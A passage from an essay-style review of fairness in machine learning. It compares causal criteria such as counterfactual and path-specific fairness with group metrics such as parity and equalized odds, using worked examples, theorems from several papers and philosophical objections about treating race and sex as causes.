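The decomposition compares two groups, which suits sex better than age. With ages from 18 to 80 there are 1,953 pairs to compare, and the number grows with the square of the number of ages. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, use rates of change instead. To measure the effect of age on a risk score through prior offences, they multiply the change in offences per year of age by the change in the score per offence. If the path is forbidden, this product has to be zero at every age and for every person, so effects on different people cannot cancel out the way they did at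 the start-up. Each forbidden path has to meet the condition by itself, so one cannot offset another. The condition covers only paths that start from the attribute, so spurious effects need separate treatment.

Edström and colleagues also restrict the permitted paths. An employer that may consider qualifications could favour one group by giving qualifications far more weight than they deserve. To prevent this, Plečko and Bareinboim proposed that a permitted effect be as large in the prediction as in the true outcome. The 2026 method applies the same idea to rates of change. If each prior offence raises the real chance of reoffending by three points, it should also raise the predicted chance by three points.

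This makes it harder to satisfy the criterion by deleting inputs. Leaving age out of the model removes its direct effect, but the model may then give prior offences too much or too little weight, because offences and age are related. Edström and colleagues' algorithm finds a prediction that meets both requirements when one exists. When none exists, the user must choose how much unfair influence to tolerate to keep the legitimate effects at their proper size.

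## The case for keeping group metrics

Counterfactual and path-specific fairness both require a causal diagram, and an outside auditor may have no basis for drawing one. Lenders often keep their scoring formulas and training data secret, but the auditor can still compare approval rates and, with repayment data, error rates. For two groups and yes-or-no decisions and outcomes, the group metrics need only the share of people in each of the eight combinations of group, decision and outcome, which Hardt and colleagues say an auditor can estimate very accurately. Two auditors with the same records will find the same gap even if they disagree about its cause. Causal analysts with the same census data can reach opposite conclusions if one treats relationship status as a confounder and the other as a mediator.

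Hardt and colleagues would avoid interpreting individual features even when the formula is public. A credit score may depend on how many bank accounts a person has, which can vary with culture and therefore with race. To call that feature fair or unfair, an auditor has to make a subjective judgement or a causal assumption. With a group metric, the auditor can measure how each group fares under all the features together without judging any one of them.

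Their study of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 shows how much this approach can do with only the distribution of scores in each racial group and the default rate at each score. The researchers imagined a lender that makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With one cut-off for everyone, black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not have either. The researchers then calculated what it would cost the lender to satisfy each metric.

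| Lending rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds reduces a lender's profit because the lender has to predict as badly for everyone as it does for the group whose defaults are hardest to predict. This loss gives the lender a reason to collect better information, as Hardt and colleagues want, whatever caused the gap between groups. A lender that uses a single cut-off for everyone has little reason to do so. But until a lender under equalized odds improves its predictions, some of the equality comes from refusing people in every group who would have repaid.

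### Parity as a goal in itself

When the pandemic stopped England's A-level exams in 2020, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that matched pupils' predicted grades to their school's past results. This raised grades at small private schools and lowered them at larger state schools, which have taught more pupils from ethnic minorities. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argue that the algorithm worked as its designers intended but reproduced past inequality. Switching to teachers' predicted grades fixed the technical problem but not the inequality between schools.

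Wachter and colleagues distinguish metrics that preserve existing bias from metrics that transform it, and recommend the second kind for achieving equality in practice. Equalized odds preserves bias because a model that perfectly predicts the recorded outcomes always satisfies it, even when those outcomes are unequal. Statistical parity does not use recorded outcomes as a standard. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls it "non-conservative" because it often forces a change in the status quo.

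*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) examines when imposing statistical parity is justified. People are born with some potential and develop it into abilities, which an employer or bank measures before deciding. Two groups with equal potential can measure differently because one suffered injustice while developing its abilities or because the measurements are biased. For example, women might have worse repayment records than men because more of them are single parents, or because lenders let men pay late without recording it. In both cases women are not responsible for the difference, which is a reason not to disadvantage them for it.

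If every plausible explanation of a gap is unjust, a regulator can require parity without knowing which one is true, which makes the non-identifiability result less damaging to the case for group metrics. But the regulator still has to rule out explanations that involve no injustice, such as free choices, and cannot do so from approval rates. Requiring parity therefore also depends on a causal claim, though a much less detailed one than a full causal diagram.

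Hertweck and colleagues also show that injustice does not always justify parity. Suppose discrimination forces mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their babies have a severe disorder. A treatment given before birth cures it but causes migraines. A perfect test would assign the treatment to more babies in that group, and any move towards equal treatment rates would mean leaving a sick baby untreated or treating a healthy one.

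In their other example, parity matters even though nobody has acted unjustly. After a flood, rescue drones save more lives in a dense city than in its suburbs, and one group happens to live mostly in the suburbs. If drones go wherever they save the most people, members of the other group might be ten times as likely to survive. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires moving some way towards equal chances of survival, balanced against the number of lives saved, but admit that this example is less conclusive. The two cases suggest that the argument for parity depends on what people need from the decision as well as on the history behind the gap.

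### Is counterfactual fairness just parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is "basically" statistical parity. If they are right, regulators could compare rates between groups without using causal diagrams. However, only one of the two halves of their argument is sound.

Counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity when nothing confounds group membership, and this half of the case for group metrics is sound. Let $\hat Y$ be a person's actual prediction and $\hat Y_{a'}$ the prediction they would get if an intervention set their group to $a'$.

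1. Counterfactual fairness requires both predictions to have the same distribution among people with the same record. Averaging over everyone in group $a$ gives $P(\hat Y = y \mid A=a) = P(\hat Y_{a'} = y \mid A=a)$.
2. If the group is independent of the background factors, members of group $a$ would have the same distribution of predictions in group $a'$ as the people already there. So $P(\hat Y_{a'} = y \mid A=a) = P(\hat Y = y \mid A=a')$.
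3. Combining the two equations gives $P(\hat Y = y \mid A=a) = P(\hat Y = y \mid A=a')$, which is statistical parity.

Kusner and colleagues had already described their criterion as a "counterfactual analog of demographic parity". Step 2 fails if there is a confounder. In the family-wealth story, a bank that bases its decisions only on savings is counterfactually fair, yet it approves 56% of one group and 44% of the other. The result also doesn't extend to path-specific fairness, because a permitted path can leave a gap between the groups.

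Rosenblatt and Witter also argue the converse, that a "trivial" modification makes any predictor that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. They treat the predictor's output as an estimate of a hidden variable, $u$, and define a new predictor that outputs only $u$. Parity makes $u$ independent of the group, and changing the group while holding $u$ fixed leaves the new prediction unchanged.

Silva objects that calling a number a hidden variable does not make it a cause. The lender that penalised every group 1 applicant by 20 points approved 40% of each group, so it would count as fair under Rosenblatt and Witter's construction. But if the hidden trait is having wealthy parents, which a change of group would not alter, every applicant's chance of approval still depends on their group.

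Silva shows that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness, using the example of a school that standardises test scores within each group. The school's predictions satisfy parity, and nothing confounds group membership. An applicant in group 0 with a standardised score of $z$ gets a prediction of exactly $z$. If the same applicant had been in group 1, the prediction would be normally distributed with mean $\rho z$ and variance $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores a person would have in the two groups. Counterfactual fairness requires the two predictions to have the same distribution for every $z$, which happens only if $\rho = 1$.

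Suppose the school admits everyone above their group's average. The share of applicants who would get a different decision in the other group is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, which is zero if $\rho=1$, a third if $\rho=0.5$ and a half if $\rho=0$.

Parity implies counterfactual fairness under stronger assumptions. Suppose $X = A + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent of the group $A$ and each person would keep the same $\varepsilon$ in any group. A linear predictor $\lambda_1 A + \lambda_2 X$ then equals $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)A + \lambda_2\varepsilon$. Parity forces $\lambda_1 = -\lambda_2$, so the predictor equals $\lambda_2\varepsilon$, which is counterfactually fair. Both the fixed $\varepsilon$ and the linear form are necessary. Without linearity, if $\varepsilon$ is symmetric around zero, a school could score group 0 by $\varepsilon$ and group 1 by $-\varepsilon$. Parity would hold,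 but the top-scoring applicants in each group would have scored lowest in the other.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness under a given causal model. Their theorem applies when the analyst can choose the model. They have a point there, because the analyst can always assume that each person, had they belonged to the other group, would have had features that led to the same prediction. That assumption fits the data and makes any predictor that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. A critic can often find another model that fits equally well and makes the same predictor unfair. So if a company can pick its own untested causal model, requiring counterfactual fairness may constrain it little more than requiring parity does. This is a good reason to demand evidence for the model, but it does not make the two criteria equivalent.

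### When the causal graph determines the metric

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that the causal graph determines which group metric, if any, is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. Let $V$ be the part of a person's features that the group does not affect. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only $V$. In the table, $Y$ is the outcome, $Y^*$ is the true outcome when the records contain errors, and $S$ indicates whether a person appears in the data.

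| Source of bias | Main links in the graph | Equivalent metric |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in recording the outcome | $V \to Y^* \to Y \leftarrow A$ | Statistical parity |
| Selection on the outcome | $V \leftrightarrow Y \to S \leftarrow A$ | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the features | $Y \leftarrow V \to S \leftarrow A$ | Calibration |

In the second row, the double arrow means that the influence may run either way. Calibration here means the sufficiency test.

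Suppose race affects whether police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. Recorded crime is then a collider of $V$ and race. As long as nobody selects people by their recorded crimes, $V$ is independent of race, so any prediction based on $V$ satisfies statistical parity.

With selection on the outcome, the data include only people with $S=1$. For example, illness and wealth might both make people more likely to have a laboratory test. This selection links $V$ to the group only through the outcome, so the link disappears among people with the same outcome, which gives equalized odds. With selection on the features, a bank might have data only on people whose finances and group led them to become customers. The group is then related to repayment only through $V$, so people with the same prediction repay at the same rate in both groups, which gives calibration.

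An example with invented clinic records shows how the choice of metric matters. Two groups each have 50 sick and 50 healthy people. A test is positive for 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in both groups. The records include all the sick and half the healthy people from group 0, but half the sick and all the healthy people from group 1. The clinic predicts illness whenever the test is positive.

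| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and healthy people in the records | 50 and 25 | 25 and 50 |
| Share predicted to be sick | 60% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive results that are correct, in the records | 89% | 67% |
| Positive results that are correct, in the whole population | 80% | 80% |

The prediction does not use group membership, and it satisfies equalized odds but fails the other two metrics. An auditor who insisted on parity would make the clinic treat identical test results differently.

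The same example shows why a fair predictor can be the most accurate one. Software that fits the records as closely as possible would give an 89% chance of illness after a positive test in group 0 and 67% in group 1, but both figures are wrong for the whole population. A predictor that uses only the test result would give 80%, because 60 of the 75 people with positive results in the records are sick. In the whole population, 80% is correct for both groups.

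Anthis and Veitch prove that, in two cases, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor in the biased data is also the most accurate of all predictors in the unbiased population. The first case is selection on the features. The second is selection on the outcome, provided the outcome is equally common in the data and the population, as in the clinic example. They give no such guarantee for recording errors, because the result depends on how the errors arose.

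They tested the idea by adding an artificial group to the UCI Adult census data and then introducing bias. When the bias came from selection on the outcome, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (86.1% versus 87.7%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (86.6% versus 85.7%). It was also more accurate on the unbiased data when the bias came from recording errors. With selection on the features, there was almost no difference between the two predictors.

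These results support group metrics only when the causal graph is known and fits the theory. Anthis and Veitch assume that nothing confounds the group and that its association with the outcome is "purely spurious", so the group does not affect the true outcome. That excludes the case where prejudiced employers reduce applicants' savings and so their ability to repay. If both the outcome and the features affect who appears in the data, none of the three metrics is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. The proof that a group metric implies counterfactual fairness also relies on faithfulness, which the example of the lender with the 20-point penalty violates.

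### Limits on removing group information from a model

Engineers often enforce parity in neural networks through fair representation learning. They train the network so that its internal summary of each input contains no information about the group, and any decision based on that summary then satisfies parity. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that this cannot be both effective and harmless when the test data have the same distribution as the training data:

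1. The method is effective only if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept. They assume that ordinary training keeps only what helps prediction, so group information must be useful in the training data.
2. The method is harmless only if it loses nothing useful for predicting outcomes in the test data, so group information must be useless there.
3. Both statements cannot be true of the same distribution.

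They also trained 660 networks on five sets of medical images. When the training and test data were alike, the method left accuracy about the same or reduced it in both groups. They then biased the training data against one group and tested the networks on unaltered images. The method helped the disadvantaged group when the bias came from corrupted images and the network could easily recognise the group from an image. It helped little when they had removed cases or changed labels, and it did substantial harm when the group was hard to recognise.

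The theorem counts against hospitals that adopt parity to improve diagnosis and then test it on data with the same bias. This is consistent with Anthis and Veitch's result, in which accuracy improves only when the target population lacks the bias. People who favor parity as a way of sharing out loans or university places may accept some loss of accuracy, so the theorem does not count against that use.

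### What group metrics can be used for

The least controversial use of group metrics is to find disparities that deserve investigation, but even this requires statistical care. Auditors often use the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of another group's. Suppose a bank treats everyone alike and approves 40% of applicants. A subgroup of 20 people would fail the rule by chance about one time in four, because its approval rate would fall below 32%. But a bank that approved 33% of one group and 40% of another would pass, even with 10,000 applicants in each group, when chance would be very unlikely to produce that gap. Ferrara recommends replacing fixed thresholds with statistical tests that account for group size and identify groups too small for any conclusion.

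Auditors can also apply parity within categories, for example by comparing people who applied for the same job. This metric, called conditional demographic parity, can show whether a gap in approvals comes from differences in what people applied for. But auditors who choose the categories are also deciding which differences to accept, so they give up some of the neutrality that made group metrics attractive.

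A group metric can sometimes refute a causal claim. Suppose a company says that its predictor is counterfactually fair and that group membership is unconfounded. If both claims are true, parity must hold, so a clear violation shows that at least one is false. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* makes this argument for university admissions. Rosenblatt and Witter tested the law school predictor that uses residuals and found that its predictions differed between groups ($p \approx 6 \times 10^{-15}$). The predictor based on estimated knowledge passed the same test ($p = 0.95$). Silva responds that a predictor can fail to be counterfactually fair because its causal model is wrong. A parity test is useful because it can expose such a model. Passing the test proves much less, as the example of the school that standardises test scores shows.

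A group metric is harder to justify as a target than as a warning. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022) argues that fairness measures are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. A gap in approvals may be a useful warning when nobody is trying to control it, but a lender told to close the gap can do so with offsetting penalties. A regulator who sets parity as a target therefore needs a moral case for equal rates, or evidence for a causal graph in which parity is the right test.

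Ferrara describes another check for such offsets. An auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's groups from those contributions. If it predicts better than chance, the system may be reaching equal rates through different reasoning for each group. But the check would also flag a lender that looked only at parental wealth, because wealth is unevenly distributed between the groups. Someone would still have to find out why the contributions differ and decide whether the reason is acceptable.

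## The objection that causal fairness rules make everyone worse off

Counterfactual and path-specific fairness restrict how a decision may depend on group membership, but don't require anyone to check its consequences. Hamed Nilforoshan, Johann Gaebler, Ravi Shroff and Sharad Goel, in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that designers should decide which outcomes they want and choose the rule that best produces them. They prove that causally fair rules almost always do worse than some other available rule, even by the standards of people who want more diversity. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) develop the argument further in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*.

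### Changing the decision or changing the attribute

Nilforoshan and colleagues sort causal criteria into two families. The first, which includes counterfactual and path-specific fairness, limits the effects of the protected attribute on decisions. The second concerns the effects of decisions, so the analyst imagines changing the decision but not the person's group.

For a college, let $Y(1)$ be whether an applicant would graduate if admitted, and $Y(0)$ whether the same applicant would graduate, perhaps from another college, if rejected. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the decision $D$ to be independent of the group $A$ among applicants with the same $Y(1)$:

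$$D \perp A \mid Y(1).$$

Counterfactual equalized odds requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same share among those who would not. Ordinary equalized odds uses the recorded outcome, which for a rejected applicant may depend on the rejection. Principal fairness, a related rule, compares applicants who have the same values of both $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$. Counterfactual predictive parity requires that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted.

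### A simulated college

The paper tests these criteria on 100,000 simulated applicants to a college that can admit half of them. A third belong to group 1, which has fewer educational opportunities. Opportunity $E$ affects academic preparation $M$, and both affect the test score $T$:

- $E = 1 - A + U_E$
- $M = E + U_M$
- $T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7U_T$

The background factors are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Average scores come out at 60 in group 0 and 51 in group 1. An admitted student graduates with probability $1/(1+e^{-M})$, which is 73% at group 0's average preparation and 50% at group 1's. The college sees only race and test score, and values admitting an applicant with record $x$ at

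$$u(x) = P(Y(1)=1 \mid X=x) + \lambda \cdot 1[A=1].$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ is the weight on diversity. The researchers set it to 1/4 and computed the best policy that satisfied each criterion. In every case, another policy admitted more students from group 1 and also produced more graduates. Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance of admission.

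A smaller invented example shows how a lottery can lose on both counts. Here 300 people apply for 150 places.

| Applicants | Number | Chance of graduating | Admitted by lottery | Admitted by alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, high score | 120 | 80% | 60 | 98 |
| Group 0, low score | 80 | 40% | 40 | 0 |
| Group 1, high score | 40 | 80% | 20 | 40 |
| Group 1, low score | 60 | 40% | 30 | 12 |

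The lottery admits 50 people from group 1 and yields 92 graduates. The alternative admits 52 from that group and yields about 115 graduates, so anyone who values graduation and does not dislike diversity will prefer it. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated, relative to a set of people, if there is another policy within the budget that everyone in the set prefers.

### Why efficient policies rarely meet the criteria

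Theorem 1 applies to people who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group, but who may disagree about how much to favour one group over another. Every efficient policy for such people uses a cut-off in each group. If a college admitted a lower-ranked applicant and rejected a higher-ranked one from the same group, it could swap them without changing the number admitted from that group, and everyone would prefer the result.

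With two groups, the college has two cut-offs to choose. If places are scarce, counterfactual equalized odds gives it three conditions to meet:

1. It fills exactly the places available.
2. It admits equal shares of each group among those who would graduate.
3. It admits equal shares of each group among those who would not.

The first two conditions fix the cut-offs, so the third can hold only by coincidence. The proof takes a few applicants who would not graduate and moves them from one side of a cut-off to the other, in a way that breaks the third condition but leaves the first two intact.

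If there are finitely many combinations of record and outcome, a joint distribution is a list of probabilities that sum to one, which we can picture as a point in a space. The result holds for "almost every" distribution in the sense that the exceptions take up no volume in that space, just as a line takes up no area on a page. For continuous scores, the paper uses a generalisation of this idea called prevalence.

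Principal fairness and path-specific fairness (including counterfactual fairness) fail in the same way. By a corollary, ordinary equalized odds does too, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to the causal criteria. With two groups, statistical parity adds only one condition, and one cut-off per group can often meet it and fill the places. Counterfactual predictive parity also generally permits efficient policies, but the paper proves that it fails in a family of cases where the group the college wants to favour has the lower average chance of graduating.

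The theorem has two practical limits. First, it assumes that applicants' values to the college vary continuously, so that hardly any tie. In one example from the paper, half of all applicants tie at the cut-off. The college can then choose which of them to admit, and an efficient policy satisfies counterfactual equalized odds even after small changes to the distribution. Institutions that sort people into coarse grades or risk categories may be closer to that example. Second, the theorem covers only exact equality and does not measure how much a fair policy loses. Tolerating a small unfair effect, as Nabi and Shpitser do when they train their models, may leave room for an efficient policy.

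### When fairness requires a lottery

Theorem 2 explains the lottery. Let $d(x)$ be the chance of admission for an applicant with record $x$, which includes the person's group, and let $X_{a'}$ be the record that person would have had in group $a'$. Counterfactual fairness requires, for every $x$ and $a'$,

$$d(x) = \sum_{x' \text{ in group } a'} d(x')\, P(X_{a'} = x' \mid X = x).$$

We assume that there are finitely many possible records, and that a person with any given record might have had any record found in another group. All the probabilities in the sum are then positive when $a'$ is not the person's own group. The proof has three steps.

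1. Let $x^*$ be a record with the highest chance of admission, $m$, and let $a'$ be a group to which $x^*$ does not belong.
2. By the formula, $m$ is a weighted average of the chances in group $a'$. None of them exceeds $m$ and every weight is positive, so all of them equal $m$.
3. For anyone outside group $a'$, the chance of admission is also a weighted average of the chances in group $a'$, so it equals $m$ too.

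If the record also contains something race does not affect, such as age in the paper's example, the proof applies separately at each age. The college could then base admission on age but not on test scores.

The paper extends the result to path-specific criteria that compare people with identical records. It concludes that the simulated college needs a single lottery even if the only forbidden path runs from race through opportunity to the test score. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the argument shows only that test scores cannot count. If race may still affect the decision directly, the college could hold a separate lottery for each racial group, with different odds, and changing an applicant's test score would not alter the result.

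The proof fails if a change of group would shift everyone's score by the same amount. Each person then has only one possible record in the other group, so step 2 equates only pairs of records, not all of them. If the shift is eight points, a college that sets cut-offs eight points apart for its two groups is counterfactually fair. Fair Add, the residual method from the law school study, assumes such a fixed shift. Zhou and colleagues also assume that each person has a single counterfactual record, which is why their best fair predictor is not a constant.

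The simulated college is close to this exception. Moving an applicant from group 1 to group 0 raises both $E$ and $M$ by one, which raises the score by $9 + E + M$. The increase varies between people only because of the term $EM$. Without that term, the increase would be eight points for everyone, and the college could admit half of each group with cut-offs of 58 and 50. That policy would be counterfactually fair, and also efficient, because it is the best possible policy for someone whose $\lambda$ is about 0.2. Theorem 1 does not rule it out, since the theorem does not cover cases in which a person's actual score determines the counterfactual one. With the $EM$ term, counterfactual fairness prevents the college from using test scores at all.

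Nilforoshan and colleagues reply that fixed shifts are likely to be rare, because race affects scores in complex ways that differ between people. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion by proving that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, changing the attribute leaves a function of the recorded variables unaffected only if the function depends solely on non-descendants of the attribute. If the attribute affects every variable, the function has to be constant. This is a serious problem for anyone who believes, as Kusner and colleagues do about the law school data, that race and sex affect every available measure. Their defence has to assume a fixed shift or something like it, which no experiment could confirm.

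Theorem 2 does not apply to versions of path-specific fairness that compare averages over broader categories of people, such as those of Nabi and Shpitser or Zhang and Bareinboim. Theorem 1 still covers them if they require equality within at least two categories.

### Whose preferences count

"Everyone" in this objection means the people who evaluate the college's policy, not the applicants. Low scorers have good reason to prefer the lottery. In the example with 300 applicants, abandoning it cuts their chance of admission from 50% to 20% in group 1 and from 50% to 0% in group 0.

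The assumed preferences also leave out any concern for how the college decides. Each person values a policy by adding up the value of the applicants it admits, and that sum cannot reflect the view that it is wrong in itself to deny an applicant a place because of race. If we add one person who cares enough about this, the lottery is no longer strongly dominated. The theorem therefore cannot refute the view that fair treatment matters for its own sake, although it does show what people who hold that view may have to give up.

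Even consequentialists can disagree about which utility to use. The college counts each admitted student's full chance of graduating, even though some would have graduated elsewhere. In the simulation, admission raises the chance of a degree from 82% to 88% for an applicant with preparation of 2, and from 38% to 50% for one with preparation of 0. Someone who wants as many people as possible to earn degrees would rather admit the second applicant, but the college's utility is higher for the first. People with these two views rank applicants within a group differently, so the theorem does not show that both would prefer the same alternative.

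The objection is stronger where places are not scarce, because turning one person away does not free a place for another. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023), which Goel co-wrote, gives the example of diabetes screening. Patients can expect to benefit from screening if their risk exceeds 1.5%. To screen the same share of each racial group, clinics would need cut-offs of about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then undergo screening that does them more harm than good, and some Asian patients would miss screening they need. This example concerns equal rates and not a causal criterion, but it shows harm to the patients themselves, which the admissions theorem does not.

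*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) makes a related objection based on distributive justice. It describes how developers often achieve equality by making every group worse off, or by worsening results for the better-performing groups, which philosophers call levelling down. It attributes this to measuring fairness only by gaps between groups, without considering how well each group fares or giving priority to the worst off.

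### Fairness as a constraint or as one aim among others

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that someone could defend a fairness rule as a moral duty regardless of its results. For example, a clinic might refuse to use race in diagnosis because using it encourages belief in inherent racial differences. They ask only that people who take this position acknowledge the harm to patients.

Other researchers include fairness among a policy's aims. In *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020), the planner first rules out any policy that could be improved for one group without harming another, then picks the least unfair of those that remain. Fairness can therefore never justify levelling down. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) treats the decision-maker's utility and a fairness score as two objectives and looks for rules where neither can be improved without reducing the other. A rule with low utility can be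 efficient in this sense if it is very fair. The two approaches differ on whether fairness is worth any loss of welfare, a moral question that the theorems don't settle.

Silva offers a different defence, though not in answer to these theorems. He says counterfactual fairness restricts predictions, and a college can pursue other aims, such as a minimum intake from a particular background, when it turns predictions into decisions. This helps a college whose fair predictions still distinguish between applicants. But under the conditions of Theorem 2, by the same proof, a fair prediction must be equal for everyone. The college could set quotas but couldn't use the predictions to rank applicants.

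Some later proposals accept the results and change the criterion. Because counterfactual fairness can force a decision-maker to ignore every input, *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) assesses the fairness of the utility function instead of the decision rule. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) compares a policy's effects on people with what would have happened in a baseline world. In its admissions example, many efficient policies satisfy the new criterion perfectly. However, a regulator has to justify the baseline, and an unjust baseline would make a poor policy look harmless.

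Judging policies by their outcomes does not guarantee more freedom in choosing one if the outcomes must also be equal. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) studies policies that are fair in both the treatment people receive and the results they can expect. Suppose a person would do six points better in group 1 than in group 0 with a treatment, and two points worse without it. If the probability of treatment must be the same in both groups, only 1/4 equalises the expected results, since $0.25 \times 6 - 0.75 \times 2 = 0$. If the person would do better in group 1 with or without the treatment, no policy can be fair in both ways.

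### Measuring the cost

How much a fair policy loses, and from which restriction, matters more to a regulator than the fact that it is dominated. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) measures the accuracy lost by closing each causal path and divides the reduction in group disparity by that loss. A regulator could use this ratio to see which closures reduce disparity most per unit of accuracy lost. On real datasets, the paper finds fairness and utility "almost always in tension", which supports the critics' general point but does not show that every causal rule loses as much as a lottery.

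This tension does not always arise. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) reports one experiment in which accuracy fell as fairness improved and another with no apparent trade-off. Kusner and colleagues describe the trade-off as a feature of "an unfair world", and Anthis and Veitch showed that a counterfactually fair predictor can be the most accurate one once the bias in the data is gone. These replies weaken the critics' case when the college's records misstate who would succeed. They do not overturn the theorems, because a consequentialist can put the corrected outcome into the utility function and apply the same reasoning.

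Nilforoshan and colleagues admit that their approach is hard to carry out, because designers have to estimate the effects of decisions and find out what people want. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues studied what people want by asking 144 Americans how a city should allocate free rides to court when Black residents live farther away and their rides cost more. In a simulation of such a city, the most efficient plan got 730 more people to court and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. When they received half of the rides, the gain fell to 710. Only 19% of respondents chose the most efficient plan, and the most popular choice matched the city's racial make-up. Most respondents would evidently give up some court appearances for a more even distribution. But every choice traded appearances against evenness, so the survey did not test whether people would accept a rule that did worse on both.

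## The objection that race and sex are not separable causes

The theorems about inefficiency and the criteria they are used against both rely on the record a person would have had in another group. Some legal scholars and philosophers deny that such a record is well defined when the groups are races or sexes. If they are right, an auditor could know exactly how a lender makes decisions and still be unable to say how much of a racial gap in lending is the direct effect of race, because measuring that effect requires a boundary between race and the rest of a person's life.

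An older form of the objection is that race cannot be manipulated. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland hold that a cause must be something an experimenter could, in principle, give to a person or withhold. Nobody can change an adult's race just before a police stop and leave everything else about them the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, compares imagining such a change to asking how many people would have used the Washington Metro on 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated that day. Imagining a Clinton inauguration means changing earlier events too, such as voter turnout. Changing the comedian Eddie Murphy's race at age 23 would likewise mean changing his education, his humour and how people had treated him since birth.

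Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, list Clark and Madelyn Glymour among the writers who reply that practical limits on what we can manipulate do not limit what can be a cause. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, yet everyone understands what that experiment would be. This reply helps Kusner and colleagues, who change a person's group only inside a model and need not assume that a white Eddie Murphy would have had the same education. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that practical limits are not fatal, but she objects that even a perfect manipulation of "race alone" would rest on a mistake about what race is.

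### Discrimination as a thick ethical concept

Kohler-Hausmann argues that discrimination is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick ethical concept. Thick concepts, such as "coward" and "brutality", describe as well as evaluate, while thin ones, such as "bad" and "right", only evaluate. People need to know a good deal about a society to apply a thick concept. She defines an act as discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way.

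She contrasts this with the "treatment effect of race", which compares how a person fares with how they would have fared if their race alone had been different. She thinks race is a status that centuries of slavery, segregation and other practices created, and that the comparison wrongly treats it as a trait like skin colour.

One of her examples is an island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. A visiting anthropologist could ask whether people would still step aside for a walker who had no cape or stick but was otherwise the same. But taking away the cape and stick also changes who people think is walking towards them. The anthropologist has to know what being a Royal means there to recognise stepping aside as a sign of low status rather than a way of coping with narrow pavements.

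Kohler-Hausmann calls this kind of account a constitutive explanation. When a wine glass breaks after a spoon strikes it, the strike is a causal explanation, while the glass's fragility is a constitutive one because it refers to what the glass is made of. She interprets a driver's statement "I didn't get a ticket because I'm white" as a constitutive explanation, which refers to the presumption of innocence and the leniency that are part of being white in the United States.

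The choice of model matters in court, where defendants who allege selective enforcement usually have to show that police did not target "similarly situated" people of another race. In robbery stings in New York, none of the 95 defendants was white. The judge still refused to order the government to disclose how it had chosen its targets, partly because the defendants could not identify a white person with a similar record who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers but had not been targeted. Kohler-Hausmann, who submitted an expert report in the case, objects that courts can add such conditions indefinitely. Criminal records and neighbourhoods differ by race because of the same history that makes race matter, and no statistical rule determines which of these differences to hold constant.

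Weinberger replies that the island experiment would work well for a narrower purpose. If people step aside for an ordinary islander who puts on a cape and picks up a stick, the anthropologist learns that they treat Royals differently, but not why they do so or whether it is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, and denies only that they do so by isolating the effect of race.

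Weinberger and Kohler-Hausmann also each think the other's account cannot distinguish discrimination from ordinary dislike. Weinberger says that without a causal test, a court could not tell an employer who rejects someone because of race from one who simply dislikes the applicant. Kohler-Hausmann says that a causal test alone does not explain why the law should give race more weight than any other trait an employer dislikes. Both are right, because a court needs to know whether race made a difference and why that difference matters.

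### The argument from modularity

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's 2020 paper turns the objection against causal diagrams. In a simple model of university admissions, sex $A$ affects the choice of department $W$, and both affect the decision $D$:

$$W = f(A), \qquad D = g(A, W).$$

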